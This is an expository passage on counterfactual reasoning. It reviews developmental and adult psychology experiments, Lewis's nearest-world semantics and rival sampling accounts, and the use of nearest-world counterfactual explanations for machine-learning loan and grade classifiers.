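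The new stories were also more detailed, which alone might have helped. A second experiment, with 64 children aged 6 or 8, therefore used the same two events in both versions and changed only their order. In the first version, Heidi notices that a cup of paint is leaking, reaches for it and knocks over another cup. In the second, she accidentally knocks over one cup and then notices that another is leaking. Both versions end with the table covered in paint. If the cup hadn't leaked in the first version, Heidi wouldn't have reached for it, and the table would be clean. In the second version, removing either event still leaves a mess.

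Eight-year-olds did better than chance with both kinds of story. Six-year-olds did so only when one event caused the other, and in those stories the simple rule "no spill, clean table" gives the right answer to half the questions. The results suggest that children first hold the right facts fixed well before age 12, but they are less clear about six-year-olds.

A later study, *Belief and Counterfactuality*, used footprints in two colours. Ben leaves blue footprints and goes out to the garden, then Sarah comes in and leaves red ones. Children choose one of four pictures to show what the floor would look like if Sarah hadn't walked on it. Choosing a clean floor suggests that the child is using the general rule, while choosing blue footprints suggests that the child has kept Ben's visit fixed. The picture with both colours shows the floor as it really is. Among 65 children aged 3 to 7, choosing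 both colours was rare, which counts against the idea that young children go wrong mainly because they can't ignore what is in front of them. The design also makes it harder to imagine that Ben would have copied Sarah, since he has already left when she comes in.

### Light boxes and falling eggs

Nyhout and Ganea (2019), in *Mature counterfactual reasoning in 4- and 5-year-olds*, replaced the stories with a box that lit up when certain blocks were placed on it, which children could easily learn to understand. The children first watched an actor try each block alone. They then saw two working blocks on the box and had to say whether the light would still have come on without one of them. A child reasoning from "no block, no light" would be expected to say no.

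In the first experiment, with 96 children, 72% of four-year-olds and 91% of five-year-olds answered both questions of this type correctly, where guessing would give 25%. Three-year-olds also seemed to do well, but not once the analysis accounted for those who said "yes" or "no" to everything. In a harder version, where the actor put the blocks on one after the other and the screen went blank before the question, the figures were 75% for four-year-olds and 85% for five-year-olds. Children therefore succeeded at a far younger age than the results of the dirty floor task suggest. But "mature" is a generous description of the four-year-olds, since only 45% of them got all six questions right in the harder version, including those where one block did nothing.

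In *Probing counterfactual thinking without counterfactual language*, Rose, Zhang and colleagues think even this task is too easy, because the children had already seen each block light the box by itself and could answer from memory. The questions also use difficult grammar, which might hold back children who can do the reasoning. Rose and colleagues therefore asked whom Granny should thank.

Granny drops two things, and Andy catches one and Suzy the other. Granny has only one thank-you sticker, and children choose who gets it. In the first experiment, the objects were different, such as a basketball and an egg. Children did better than chance from about 4 years old, though some may have rewarded whoever saved the thing they liked more. In the second, both objects were the same, but one was above something fragile, such as a carton of eggs. The estimated age at which children began to beat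 chance rose to 4.7. In the third, it was 5.0. Children in that experiment saw what was underneath only after the catch, so they couldn't work out the danger beforehand. By 7 or 8, children answered almost like adults.

These ages apply to children who passed a warm-up question about who was standing where. In the third experiment, 101 children failed it and 240 took part, so the estimates may overstate how well the youngest groups do. Even in that experiment, a child could look at the eggs after the catch and apply the rule that falling basketballs break eggs. Rose and colleagues accept that imagining a future fall is hard to distinguish here from imagining a past one. Granny's sticker tests whether children compare what happened with something worse, while Max's shoes test a different skill more closely connected with nearness, which is keeping a second cause in place.

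Another way to test children without counterfactual grammar is to look for regret. In an experiment that Rafetseder and Perner describe, children chose one of two boxes and then saw that the other contained a better prize. The next day, they could give up a token to switch. Among those who had been less happy after seeing the better prize, none of the five-year-olds switched, but two-thirds of the seven-year-olds and nearly all the nine-year-olds did. This is weak evidence about the five-year-olds, who might feel regret without thinking to act on it, but it fits a gradual improvement during the school years.

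Kominsky, Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest that young children can imagine alternatives but consider different ones from adults. In their experiments, which used simple physical events instead of stories, children struggled with the counterfactual questions, although they could do the required simulation when asked to predict what would happen. The researchers' suggestion seems to summarize the evidence better than any single age at which children begin to reason counterfactually. Children who say that Carol's floor would be clean have imagined an alternative, and the dispute is over whether they kept the right facts when they imagined it.

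The adults' answers are more relevant to Lewis. Adults overwhelmingly keep Max's footprints, Marie's swim and the mother's choice of shelf. His theory requires this, but so do Kment's principle and most other serious theories, so the agreement isn't strong evidence for overall similarity in particular.

### Rating the nearness of a memory

Felipe De Brigard and colleagues have examined similarity more directly in a group of studies. In *Counterfactual Plausibility and Comparative Similarity*, Stanley, Stewart and De Brigard (2017) asked whether people find imagined alternatives to their own past more plausible when they are more like what happened. An alternative is "plausible" here to the extent that people find it believable that it could have occurred.

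The study analysed data from 44 people, who each first described 17 good and 17 bad events from the last five years. One example was tripping over a backpack in a chemistry class while everybody stared. A week later, they spent 12.5 seconds on each memory, imagining a better or worse way it could have gone, such as jumping over the backpack. The next day they imagined the same alternatives again. They rated each from 1 to 7 for plausibility, similarity to the real event and ease of imagining, among other things.

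Ratings of similarity and plausibility had a correlation of about 0.41, whether the alternative was better or worse than what happened. (A correlation of 1 means that the two ratings rise together perfectly, and 0 means that neither helps to predict the other.) Ease of imagining correlated less with plausibility, at 0.15 for worse alternatives and 0.22 for better ones. This fits poorly with the simulation heuristic, the idea that people judge how plausible an event is by how easily they can imagine it.

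A correlation of 0.41 is respectable, but it accounts for only about 17% of the variation in plausibility. The analysis also pooled about 650 ratings of each kind from the same 44 people. Someone who tends to rate everything highly would help produce a correlation even if similarity did not affect their judgments of plausibility.

The averages are also a reason for caution. When people improved on a good memory, they rated the result 3.99 for similarity on average, against 2.72 when they made a good memory worse. Yet the plausibility ratings were almost the same, at 4.31 and 4.23. If similarity were the main thing that made an alternative plausible, the plausibility ratings should have differed more. Perhaps a bad turn of events feels unlike a happy memory because of its mood, but still seems likely to have happened.

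Later experiments tried to change how similar an imagined world seemed, to test whether similarity affects plausibility, which correlations can't show. De Brigard, Henne and Stanley (2021) report seven studies with 6,405 participants in total in *Perceived similarity of imagined possible worlds affects judgments of counterfactual plausibility*. When people attended to differences between an imagined world and the actual one, they rated the imagined world as less similar and tended to find the counterfactual less plausible. Attending to what the worlds had in common had the opposite effect. This is much better evidence that judgments of similarity matter, although thinking about obstacles or differences could also lower plausibility directly. It also suggests that people have no fixed measure of how near a world is, since shifting their attention changes their judgment.

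Morales-Torres, Miceli and De Brigard (2026) re-examined ease of imagining in *Plausibility in episodic counterfactual thinking does not depend on the difficulty*, which reports three experiments with 91, 468 and 77 people. Plausibility was related to both difficulty and vividness, but did not depend solely on either. When people produced several alternatives, the most plausible and vivid came first, without any matching change in difficulty. These experiments strengthen the case against ease of imagining as the explanation of plausibility, but they did not test similarity, so they don't show that similarity is the better explanation.

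### Two questions about one world

None of these studies tests Lewis's rule, even though Stanley and colleagues present their work as building on it. Lewis gave conditions for the truth of counterfactual sentences, but in their abstract they credit him with the claim that people estimate plausibility by comparing worlds. They also concede there that he didn't develop his notion of similarity for psychological research.

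The participants' ratings concern how easily the student who tripped in the chemistry class could have jumped over the backpack, which depends on how far away the nearest worlds are in which she jumps. Lewis's truth conditions answer a different question, whether everybody would still have stared if she had jumped. That depends on what happens in those nearest worlds, however far away they are.

The plausibility of a supposition doesn't settle which conditionals about it are true. Some conditionals about what would have happened under a different law of gravity are true, even though it is hardly plausible that gravity might have followed one. And knowing that a tossed coin could quite plausibly have landed the other way doesn't tell us whether anybody would then have won money. In *Counterfactuals*, Lewis called the comparison between suppositions comparative possibility. He counted one supposition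 as "more possible" than another if some world where it holds is nearer than any world where the other does. The memory studies can provide some evidence about comparative possibility, but not about whether people accept "if A, would C" by looking for C in the nearest A-worlds.

Stanley and colleagues asked people how similar the imagined situation was to the real event, and people presumably answered by everyday standards of similarity, which Lewis rejected because of the Nixon's button example. A participant would no doubt rate the world where the button fails as more similar to ours than the world where it starts a war.

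A proper test of Lewis's rule as a description of how people reason would give them an antecedent that could come about in two ways, with different consequences. The experimenters would vary how similar each way was to the real events, while keeping its probability the same, and ask people what would have happened. If the answers followed the more similar way, that would support the rule. The stolen coat example from the dispute with Hájek has nearly this form, and most people's judgments about it seem to go against the rule.

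### Changing the causes a little

In a rival account, people imagine alternatives by varying causes at random instead of searching for the nearest world. Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp set it out in *An Improved Probabilistic Account of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2015). The reasoner starts with a model of what caused what. Each underlying cause keeps its actual value with some probability, called its stability. Otherwise it takes a new value at random, with common values more likely than rare ones. The reasoner then works out the effects, and can repeat the process to see what usually follows.

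To see how stability works in the dirty floor example, suppose Max comes in with dirty shoes on one day in ten, and that he did so today. With a stability of 0.8, his visit stays the same in 80% of the imagined cases. In the other 20% it is drawn again at random, with a one in ten chance that he comes in with dirty shoes. Max therefore dirties the floor in 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 82%, of cases. With a stability of 1 he always dirties it, which matches the adult answer that the floor would still be dirty. With a stability of 0 he dirties it only 10% of the time, so the floor would probably be clean. On this account, young children and adults could reach their answers by the same process, with children giving too little weight to what actually happened. These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has shown that children's stability is low.

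Quillien and colleagues, in *Causal inference shapes counterfactual plausibility* (2023), tested whether people reason in this way when they have to work out the causes for themselves. They told participants about the diet of a fictional animal that had eaten, say, one berry today, and asked how much food it could plausibly have eaten instead. When the amount eaten gave a clue to a hidden cause further back, people inferred the state of that cause and used it to judge the alternatives. The range of amounts they found plausible was very close to the range the model predicted.

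An invented example shows why this could matter for nearness. A hypothetical animal eats one to four berries on cold days and five to eight on warm days, and it ate four today. Five is numerically closer to four than one is, but eating five would have required warm weather, whereas the animal could have eaten one on the same cold day. If people infer from the four berries that today was cold and keep that fixed, one berry should seem a more plausible alternative than five.

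A supporter of similarity can reply that worlds can also be alike in their weather, and that this should count for more than a few berries. The reply is fair, but it uses causes to decide how much each similarity counts, as Kment did and Lewis couldn't. The sampling account also supplies probabilities, which an order of nearness lacks, so two equally likely coat thieves are sampled equally often, regardless of when each passed by.

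The sampling account also has a drawback. If Max dirties the floor in 82% of cases, the account gives a degree of confidence that the floor would have been dirty, but calling that claim true or false requires a threshold. Thresholds bring back the problem with combining conditionals that Leitgeb's proposal ran into. The sampling account looks more promising than similarity alone as a description of what people find plausible, but it isn't yet a replacement for truth conditions.

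### When adults change the past

Lewis thought that people hold the past fixed unless the conversation prompts them to backtrack. Experiments with adults mostly support this, though the results vary with the question asked.

In *Do We "Do"?*, Steven Sloman and David Lagnado (2005) described three billiard balls, where the first ball's movement causes the second to move, and the second's movement causes the third to move. They asked people to imagine that the second ball could not move. Most said the first ball would still move, so they did not change the cause to fit its missing effect. But the words "could not move" suggest that something is holding the second ball in place, which makes it easy to suppose that the first still moves.

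In *Two Causal Theories of Counterfactual Conditionals*, Lance Rips (2010) asked people about the parts of simple machines and found that they often reasoned back from a part that hadn't worked to the parts that should have made it work. Grosu, Le and Ganea later extended this work with adults in *Backwards counterfactuals and the closest possible world*, and describe the backward order of events as one thing that makes counterfactual reasoning complex.

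These results may differ because of what people think they have to explain. Tobias Gerstenberg, Christos Bechlivanidis and David Lagnado (2013), in *Back on track*, tested this by changing the order of their questions. When asked directly what would have followed from a different event, people mostly kept the earlier causes as they were. People who first had to consider what would have caused the different event were more likely to backtrack, and this changed their answers about what would have followed.

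This is close to what Lewis said about Jim and Jack. Once someone asks how proud Jim could have come to ask for help, they suppose that the two never quarrelled. It also suggests that an adult might give the five-year-old's answer about the dirty floor if first asked why Carol would have taken her shoes off, and only then whether the floor would be clean. If the adult decides that somebody at the door must have told both children to, then Max would have left no footprints either.

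## The crash on the way home and which facts people change first

In the experiments with puppets and billiard balls, the experimenter said what had been different and people worked out what would have followed. In a famous study of adults, reported in *The Simulation Heuristic*, Kahneman and Tversky (1981) asked students to choose the difference themselves. The students were told about Mr Jones, a banking executive who dies in a car crash on his way home from work. He brakes hard for an amber light, although he could easily have driven through. When the light changes and he sets off again, a truck driven by a teenage boy on drugs charges into the junction and hits his car. Jones's family and friends keep thinking "If only...", and the students had to finish the thought.

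In one version of the story, Jones leaves the office at his regular time but drives home along the shore instead of taking his usual route, because the day is exceptionally clear. In the other, he takes his usual route but leaves early to do chores for his wife, who is ill. The table shows what the students changed in their first answers.

| Fact changed | Unusual route (65 answers) | Unusual time (62 answers) |
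|---|---|---|
| The route | 33 (51%) | 8 (13%) |
| The time he left | 2 (3%) | 16 (26%) |
| Stopping at the amber light | 14 (22%) | 19 (31%) |
| The boy being there | 13 (20%) | 18 (29%) |
| Something else | 3 (5%) | 1 (2%) |

(These counts add up to slightly more than the 62 and 61 students who are supposed to have taken part.)

Of the 59 answers that changed either the route or the time, 49 replaced the unusual fact with the usual one. But in the unusual-time version, more students changed Jones's braking, or removed the boy, than changed the early departure.

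Nobody wrote that Jones would have been safe if he had reached the junction two or three seconds earlier. That tiny change would have removed the most improbable part of the story, the meeting of the two vehicles.

Kahneman and Tversky distinguished three kinds of change. A "downhill" change removes something surprising, an "uphill" change adds something unlikely, and a "horizontal" change swaps one arbitrary value for another that is just as likely, such as a slightly different arrival time. They found that people mostly make downhill changes, rarely make uphill ones and never make horizontal ones. The terms come from cross-country skiing, where going down from A to B is often much quicker than climbing back. They proposed that, in people's minds, an exception is likewise closer to the norm than the norm is to the exception.

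People's answers also depend on whose point of view they take. In another version of the story, the boy was named Tom, and he quarrelled with his father, grabbed the keys from the living-room table and drove off. Among students who completed "If only..." for Tom's relatives, 68% removed him from the scene, usually by having the keys somewhere else. Only 28% of those who answered for Jones's relatives mentioned Tom.

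### Missing a flight by five minutes

Kahneman and Tversky explained these answers by the simulation heuristic. They suggested that people run through events in their heads, much like running a computer model, and judge how close an outcome came to happening by how easily the simulation produces it. Later studies of remembered events called this heuristic into question.

In their other well-known example, two travellers, Mr Crane and Mr Tees, share a limousine to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive 30 minutes after their flights should have left. Crane's flight left on time, but Tees's was late and left just five minutes ago. Asked who would be more upset, 96% of students chose Tees. Both men had expected to miss their flights, but Tees only has to imagine saving five minutes to have caught his.

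People gave great weight to five minutes at the airport, but nobody thought of two seconds at the junction. This may be because Tees was trying to arrive sooner, so every minute saved would have helped. Jones had no reason to aim for one second rather than another, and arriving slightly earlier or later would have saved him. The size of a change may matter to people mainly when they already want it to go in a particular direction.

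The simulation heuristic does not specify how much else people should change when they imagine an event. Kahneman and Tversky asked how someone would imagine the consequences of a civil war in Saudi Arabia. That person could add the war to the world as it is and change as little else as possible, or first adjust their picture of the country until a civil war there seemed unsurprising. The second method is a kind of backtracking, and the two methods could give quite different forecasts.

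*Norm Theory* (Kahneman and Miller, 1986) extended this account by arguing that people often judge an event against alternatives that the event itself brings to mind, rather than against expectations they already had. Some of these alternatives are memories of similar occasions, and others are made up on the spot. Suppose a diner tastes the soup and winces. If a second diner then tries the same soup and stifles a cry, an onlooker will not be surprised, even if they had predicted nothing of the kind, because the second event reminds them of the first. An event seems abnormal when alternatives unlike it come to mind easily.

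Norm theory calls a fact mutable if people readily imagine it having been different. Kahneman and Miller mention that Lewis's *Counterfactuals* discusses the intuition that some alternatives are closer to reality than others, and they explain this intuition psychologically. They suggest that a possibility feels close if one can reach it by changing mutable facts, though this feeling doesn't determine whether a counterfactual is true.

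### Exceptions, choices and actions

Much of the evidence about mutability comes from asking people who would feel worse. Mr Adams has an accident on his regular route home, and Mr White has a similar one on a route he takes only when he wants a change of scenery. In Kahneman and Miller's survey, 82% said White would be more upset. In another of their examples, a driver who almost never gives lifts and one who often does each pick up a hitch-hiker who robs them. 88% of people expected the first driver to feel more regret, but 77% thought others would criticise the second more, so expected regret doesn't simply follow expected blame. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) reports replicating this kind of result in two preregistered studies with 684 participants.

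People also mentally undo actions more readily than failures to act. George sells his shares in one company to buy shares in another, and ends up $1,200 worse off than if he had kept them. Paul considers a similar switch, decides against it and misses out on the same amount. Kahneman and Miller report that 92% of the people asked thought George would feel more regret. They suggest that people find it easier to imagine not doing something they did than doing something they didn't do.

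A third regularity concerns control. In *Counterfactual thinking about controllable events*, McCloy and Byrne (2000) found that people change controllable actions more when the actions seem inappropriate. Control can outweigh the preference for what is normal. Dixon and Byrne (2011) describe studies in which people wished a man had not made his usual stop at a bar, which is an uphill change. They also cite evidence that people leave an unusual route alone if the driver took it to collect medicine for his sick wife. This may help explain why fewer students changed Jones's early departure than his scenic drive, since he left early to help his wife but took the shore road only for the view.

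Finally, people tend to keep causes and change effects. Kahneman and Miller gave people a list of ten weightlifters' body weights and the most each had lifted. The last entry broke the pattern. Among those who changed one number to make that entry less surprising, 86% changed the weight lifted rather than the body weight. This resembles Lewis's default against backtracking, although the task involved correcting a list of figures rather than imagining a different past.

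### "If only" and "because"

When people imagine how an event could have been avoided, the fact they change is often not the one they name as the cause. One might expect the two to match if Lewis's counterfactual analysis of causation is right. Byrne (2026), in *Imaginative Thought*, describes studies of a scenario in which a drunk driver swerves into a man driving home by an unusual route. People tend to say that the crash would not have happened if the man had taken his regular route, but that the drunk driver caused it.

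Mandel and Lehman (1996), in *Counterfactual Thinking and Ascriptions of Cause and Preventability*, found that people's "if only" thoughts overlapped mainly with their thoughts about how someone could have prevented the outcome. In one experiment, making a fact easier or harder to imagine differently changed people's "if only" answers but had no reliable effect on their judgments of cause.

This doesn't refute the counterfactual analysis of causation. Without the drunk driver there would have been no crash, and without the unusual route there would have been none either, so both count as causes. The analysis doesn't cover which of them people will mention.

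An experiment with two envelopes shows the same split without a crash. A friend can win some chocolates by doing a multiplication in her head in 30 seconds. One envelope contains an easy sum, such as 7 × 3, and the other a hard one, such as 67 × 83. She picks the hard one and fails. When people completed "if only", they tended to say "she had chosen the other envelope". They also favoured things within her control, such as this choice, when asked for their best explanation beginning "it wouldn't have happened if". But when the explanation began "it happened because", they mentioned things outside her control, such as the time limit, the lack of pen and paper, or bad luck, just as often as things within it.

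Byrne's explanation is that people consider the same possibilities in both cases but choose from them differently. To explain why something happened, they look for a strong cause that goes together with the outcome. To say how it could have gone differently, they look for the fact that is easiest to replace, which may be only a background condition that allowed the outcome. People can easily replace the first envelope with the second, but they have no obvious number of seconds to substitute for 30.

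Causal pluralists give a different explanation. They think some causes make a difference to the outcome, while others produce it by passing on energy or force, as a truck does when it hits a car. On this view, the unusual route is the first kind of cause and the drunk driver is the second. This fits the crash well but the envelopes badly, because a time limit or a missing pen doesn't pass on any force. A pluralist could widen the second kind to include any mechanism, but would then have to explain how a missing pen can be part of one.

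The envelope case therefore seems to fit Byrne's explanation better than the simplest kind of pluralism. Her larger claim, that imagined alternatives drive causal judgments, has mixed support. In one study she describes, a runner loses a race because of a painkiller's side effects. People judged the painkiller a stronger cause when another painkiller without side effects was available, and a weaker one when the alternative would have had the same side effects.

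On the other side, Mandel (2003), in *Effect of Counterfactual and Factual Thinking on Causal Judgments*, asked 192 students to recall a conflict with somebody. Some thought about what they or the other person could have done differently, and the rest about what that person had actually done to cause the result. They then rated how far the person had caused the conflict, could have prevented it, was to blame and had control. Overall, the ratings did not differ reliably between the two groups. For conflicts from the last month, however, students who thought about what had actually happened gave higher ratings. Byrne could reply that people imagine alternatives even when nobody tells them to, but this makes her claim harder to test.

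Part of the split may come from what people compare the event with. Kahneman and Miller borrow an example from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, in which a man with a stomach ulcer eats parsnips and gets indigestion. His wife compares today with other days and blames the parsnips, while his doctor compares him with other patients and blames the ulcer. The crash could work the same way, since the route stands out among the man's drives home and the drunk driver stands out among the drivers he might have met.

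These experiments mostly test people who read about someone else's misfortune. *Postdecisional counterfactual thinking by actors and readers* (Girotto, Ferrante and colleagues, 2007) reports eight studies in which readers imagined undoing a character's choice to tackle a problem, while people who had made the same choice and failed imagined changing features of the problem. The preference for changing what was under someone's control may therefore be weaker when people think about their own failures.

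### Downhill and back up

A distance in the strict mathematical sense is the same in both directions, and the common distance functions in machine learning share this property. Kahneman and Tversky's skier example suggests that people's sense of nearness depends on direction, but the crash study's results don't quite show this.

Jones could take the usual road or the shore road and leave at the usual time or early, which gives four possible journeys. In the unusual-route version, he takes the shore road at the usual time. Changing the route would make the journey entirely usual, while changing the time would make both the route and the time unusual. In the unusual-time version, he takes the usual road but leaves early, so the effects of the two changes are reversed. In both versions, people preferred the change that made the journey entirely usual.

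Suppose the distance between two journeys is a fixed amount for a different route plus a fixed amount for a different time. The amount for the route would have to be smaller than the amount for the time to fit the first version and larger to fit the second, so no distance of this kind can fit both. A more complicated distance could fit both and still be the same in both directions. It would place the usual journey close to both of the journeys Jones makes in the stories, and the journey with both an unusual route and an unusual time far from both.

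The cases of Adams and White are better evidence of an asymmetry because they compare the same two kinds of route in opposite directions. White would have had to take his usual route, while Adams would have had to leave his. If people are more upset when a better outcome was nearer, White's result suggests that the downhill distance, from the unusual route to the usual one, is shorter. The evidence is still indirect, since White might also be upset at having taken a detour he didn't need.

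Asymmetry alone doesn't conflict with Lewis's rule. Each world has its own spheres, rather than a fixed distance to every other world, so the ranking around one world need not agree with the ranking around another. A world can be at the centre even if what happens there is exceptional, and context can change which similarities count.

Lewis's four criteria fit the students' answers less well. If the antecedent is "Jones got home safely", the criteria should pick out the nearest world where that is true. A small miracle could bring about any of the changes to Jones's own behaviour, so the second criterion favours the latest change, which leaves our history intact for longest. That ranks driving through the amber light first, turning onto a different road second and leaving the office at a different time third. This ranking is the same in both versions of the story, but the students' answers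 changed with what was usual for Jones.

One could add normality to the criteria, but it would be strange to call the result similarity. If Jones has done something unusual, a world where he does the usual thing is more normal than ours, but that doesn't make it more similar to ours.

The sampling account of Lucas and Kemp explains the asymmetry more naturally. Suppose, using invented figures, that Jones takes the shore road one day in 20 and that his route has a stability of 0.8, meaning people redraw it at random, according to how often he takes each road, in 20% of the cases they imagine. If he took the shore road today, people imagine him on the usual road in 0.2 × 0.95, or 19%, of cases. If he took the usual road, they imagine him on the shore road in only 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, by Rehder, Zheng and colleagues, tests several models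 that combine the actual facts with prior expectations in this way. In the study, 47 students learned how four hormones affect one another in mice and then judged what would have been true of particular mice. Two of the models gave the best fit for about 70% of the students, though no model predicted the full range of answers.

But sampling alone doesn't explain why nobody mentioned the two seconds. If people redrew the exact moment when Jones reached the junction, he would survive in nearly every case, so a different arrival time should be a common answer. Perhaps people do imagine it but don't think it worth mentioning, but sampling wouldn't explain that either.

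Van Hoeck, Watson and Barbey (2015), in *Cognitive neuroscience of human counterfactual reasoning*, say that people follow the nearest-world constraint when they reason counterfactually, meaning that they make the fewest independent changes to what happened. They also say that people often change whatever was most unexpected or most under their control. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because arriving at the crash site two seconds earlier would also be a single small change.

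Jones would presumably have survived if he had taken his usual route, driven through the amber light or arrived two seconds earlier, and Lewis's rule can count all these conditionals as true. Mutability helps explain which of them a grieving family will say aloud. Someone explaining a refused loan has a similar choice, since many changes to the application might have reversed the decision. A formula based only on the size of the change could easily select one that, like arriving two seconds earlier, people are unlikely to think of.

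## The refused loan and how the nearest world became a calculation

A bank's computer refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that the bank give that income as the reason and add: "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." They called this a counterfactual explanation. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, credits them as the first to use Lewis's account to explain the decisions of machine-learning programs.

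The added sentence is an ordinary counterfactual conditional. It can be true even if £45,000 wasn't the lowest income that would have worked, since the bank might have lent to the same person at £41,000. Nearness matters when the bank chooses which income to mention. Wachter and colleagues wanted the figure to come from the "closest possible world", meaning the one reached by the smallest change that gives the person the result he or she wants.

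Wachter and colleagues hoped to use counterfactual explanations to avoid explaining how the program works inside. A large neural network, a classifier built from many simple connected units, can have more than ten million adjustable numbers. Researchers often dealt with this by fitting a simple model that imitates the classifier near one person's data. Wachter and colleagues compared this to telling a driver which way is north. That direction is good enough for a short trip, but on a longer one, a road that starts northwards may double back.

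In their demonstration, someone wants to bring a score down to −10. A straight line fitted to the score curve at that person's position predicts −10 at a point where the actual score is 91.5. A counterfactual explanation gives a point where the actual score is low enough. They acknowledged that the two methods serve different purposes, and that a counterfactual would not help someone who wanted to know how the score responds to small changes.

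### From knowledge to credit scores

Wachter and colleagues arrived at possible worlds through the theory of knowledge. Many philosophers had analysed knowledge as justified true belief. A justification is a sort of explanation, because it answers the question "Why do you believe that?" Wachter and colleagues thought it might therefore suggest new ways to explain a program's decisions.

A justified true belief isn't always knowledge. Suppose someone looks at a stopped clock that shows three o'clock, and by luck it is three. Their belief is true and they have a decent reason for it, but they hardly know the time. In 1981 the American philosopher Robert Nozick added a requirement, now called the sensitivity condition, that the person would not believe the claim if it were false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* explains that this means the person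 doesn't believe the claim in the closest world where it is false. The person looking at the clock fails this test because, in the closest worlds where it isn't three, the clock still shows three.

Sensitivity requires that if p were false, S would not believe p. Wachter and colleagues replaced the first p with a different proposition, q, so that if q were false, S would not believe p. They claimed that q then explains why S believes p. Their example is someone who thinks a person is trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn. In the loan case, the classifier replaces S, its verdict on the applicant replaces the belief, and the applicant's income replaces q.

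Nozick wanted to know whether a belief tracks the truth. The new condition doesn't test this, since the Capricorn explanation is correct even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty. This is an advantage for explaining decisions, because a bank can say what its decision depended on even if nobody knows what makes people repay loans. Nozick's condition also faced apparent counterexamples as part of a theory of knowledge, as Roush recounts in *Sensitivity and Closure*. They matter less here, because explaining a classifier's decision doesn't require claiming that the classifier knows anything.

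But the change from p to q makes the condition fail for the paper's own main example. Let q be "the applicant earns £30,000". In the nearest worlds where q is false, the applicant presumably earns £30,001 or £29,999, and the bank still refuses the loan. On Lewis's rule, it is therefore false that the applicant would have got the loan if their income had not been £30,000.

The formal definition avoids this problem by requiring specific new values. An explanation has roughly this form: the program returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and it would have returned another score if those variables had taken the specified new values and everything else had stayed the same. In the ideal explanation, the new values differ from the old ones as little as possible.

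### Words on a web page

Some older programs gave explanations that were easy to turn into counterfactuals. An expert system, which applies rules people have written, might recommend a tax cut because its rules call for one when a country has both high inflation and a trade deficit, and this country does. Wachter and colleagues restated this as two conditionals. The system would not recommend a tax cut if inflation were lower, or if there were no trade deficit. A classifier that has learned from data usually has no such rules to restate.

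The closest forerunner in machine learning came from online advertising. Companies don't want their adverts to appear next to pornography or hate speech, so they use classifiers to screen web pages, and somebody has to explain why a particular page was blocked. Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, defined an explanation as a minimal set of words whose removal from a document changes its class. Their earlier working paper on the problem, *Explaining Documents' Classifications*, is dated 2011.

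In one of their examples, the classifier stops labelling a page as adult content when six words are removed, including "erotic", "adult" and "welcome". The less obvious word, "welcome", fits because adult sites often greet visitors with a welcome message that asks them to confirm their age.

A set of words is minimal here if removing only some of them would not be enough. A minimal set isn't always the nearest. A page might have one minimal set of two words and another of six, and if distance is the number of words removed, only the first can be nearest. Wachter and colleagues called this the machine-learning work most like their own, but pointed out that the method can only delete words. It can't easily be extended to features such as income, which can go up or down by any amount, so they needed a formula for distance for such features.

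### Hitting the target and staying close

The method starts with a trained classifier that gives each input a score. Call the applicant's actual features x and the score they want y′. A program then searches for an alternative input, x′, that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

In the first term, f(x′) is the classifier's score for the alternative. The term is zero when this score equals the target, and it grows with the square of the difference. The second term, d, is the distance function, which penalises alternatives that are further from the real applicant. The number λ (lambda) sets how much missing the target matters compared with distance. The program repeats the search with increasing values of λ until the score is close enough to the target.

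Suppose, for simplicity, that the score is just yearly income in thousands of pounds, that the applicant has 30 and needs 45, and that distance is the change in income. When λ is 0.01, the best choice is to stay at 30, because moving would add more distance than it would take off the penalty for missing the target. The best income is 40 when λ is 0.1, 44.5 when λ is 1, and 44.95 when λ is 10. As λ grows, the best income approaches 45 without reaching it, so the bank would have to round up or aim slightly higher.

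Finding a counterfactual is much like training a classifier. Both use an optimiser, a program that looks for a minimum in small steps, except that here it adjusts the data instead of the classifier's internal weights, which stay fixed. Wachter and colleagues found that any optimiser capable of training the classifier seemed to work about equally well.

A search that moves in small steps can end at a point that is better than its surroundings but not the best overall. They therefore ran the search from several random starting points and kept the best result. The bank can offer the other results as additional explanations.

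### A grade average of 8.4

Which alternative is nearest depends heavily on the distance function. One obvious choice is Euclidean distance, the length of a straight line between two points. To calculate it, one squares the change in each feature, adds the squares and takes the square root. Wachter and colleagues first tried this distance without the square root.

They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their previous grade average, entrance exam score and race. They scaled the predictions so that 0 was average, then asked what would have to change for each of five students to get a prediction of 0. In the results below, race could take only the two values found in the data. Each cell gives the grade average first and the exam score second.

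| Student | Actual figures | Unweighted distance | Weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 and 39.0 | 1.5 and 38.4 | 3.1 and 34.0 |
| 2 | 3.7 and 48.0 | −1.6 and 45.9 | 3.7 and 32.4 |
| 3 | 3.3 and 28.0 | 5.3 and 28.9 | 3.3 and 33.5 |
| 4 | 2.4 and 28.5 | 4.8 and 29.4 | 2.4 and 35.8 |
| 5 | 2.7 and 18.3 | 8.4 and 20.6 | 2.7 and 34.9 |

For the third and fourth students, the explanations under both distances also changed race from black to white. The network predicted that the first two students would do better than average, so their explanations describe how they could have done worse.

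With the unweighted distance, the fifth student needs a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that usually ends at 4, and the second needs a negative average. This happens because the unweighted distance ignores the difference in units. It treats a five-point change in grade average, which is impossible, as equal to a five-point change in exam score, which is modest. These students' grade averages differ by at most 1.3, while their exam scores differ by almost 30.

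The weighted distance divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which measures how much people typically differ on that feature. For bank balances, it is the median of the differences between each customer's balance and the median balance. If five customers have 10, 15, 20, 30 and 500, the median is 20 and the differences are 10, 5, 0, 10 and 480, so the median absolute deviation is 10. If the richest customer had only 40, it would still be 10, but the standard deviation, a more common measure of spread, would fall from about 193 to about 11. Wachter and colleagues preferred the median version because a few extreme cases hardly affect it.

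They then added up the divided changes without squaring them:

d(x, x′) = the sum, over all features, of (size of the change ÷ median absolute deviation)

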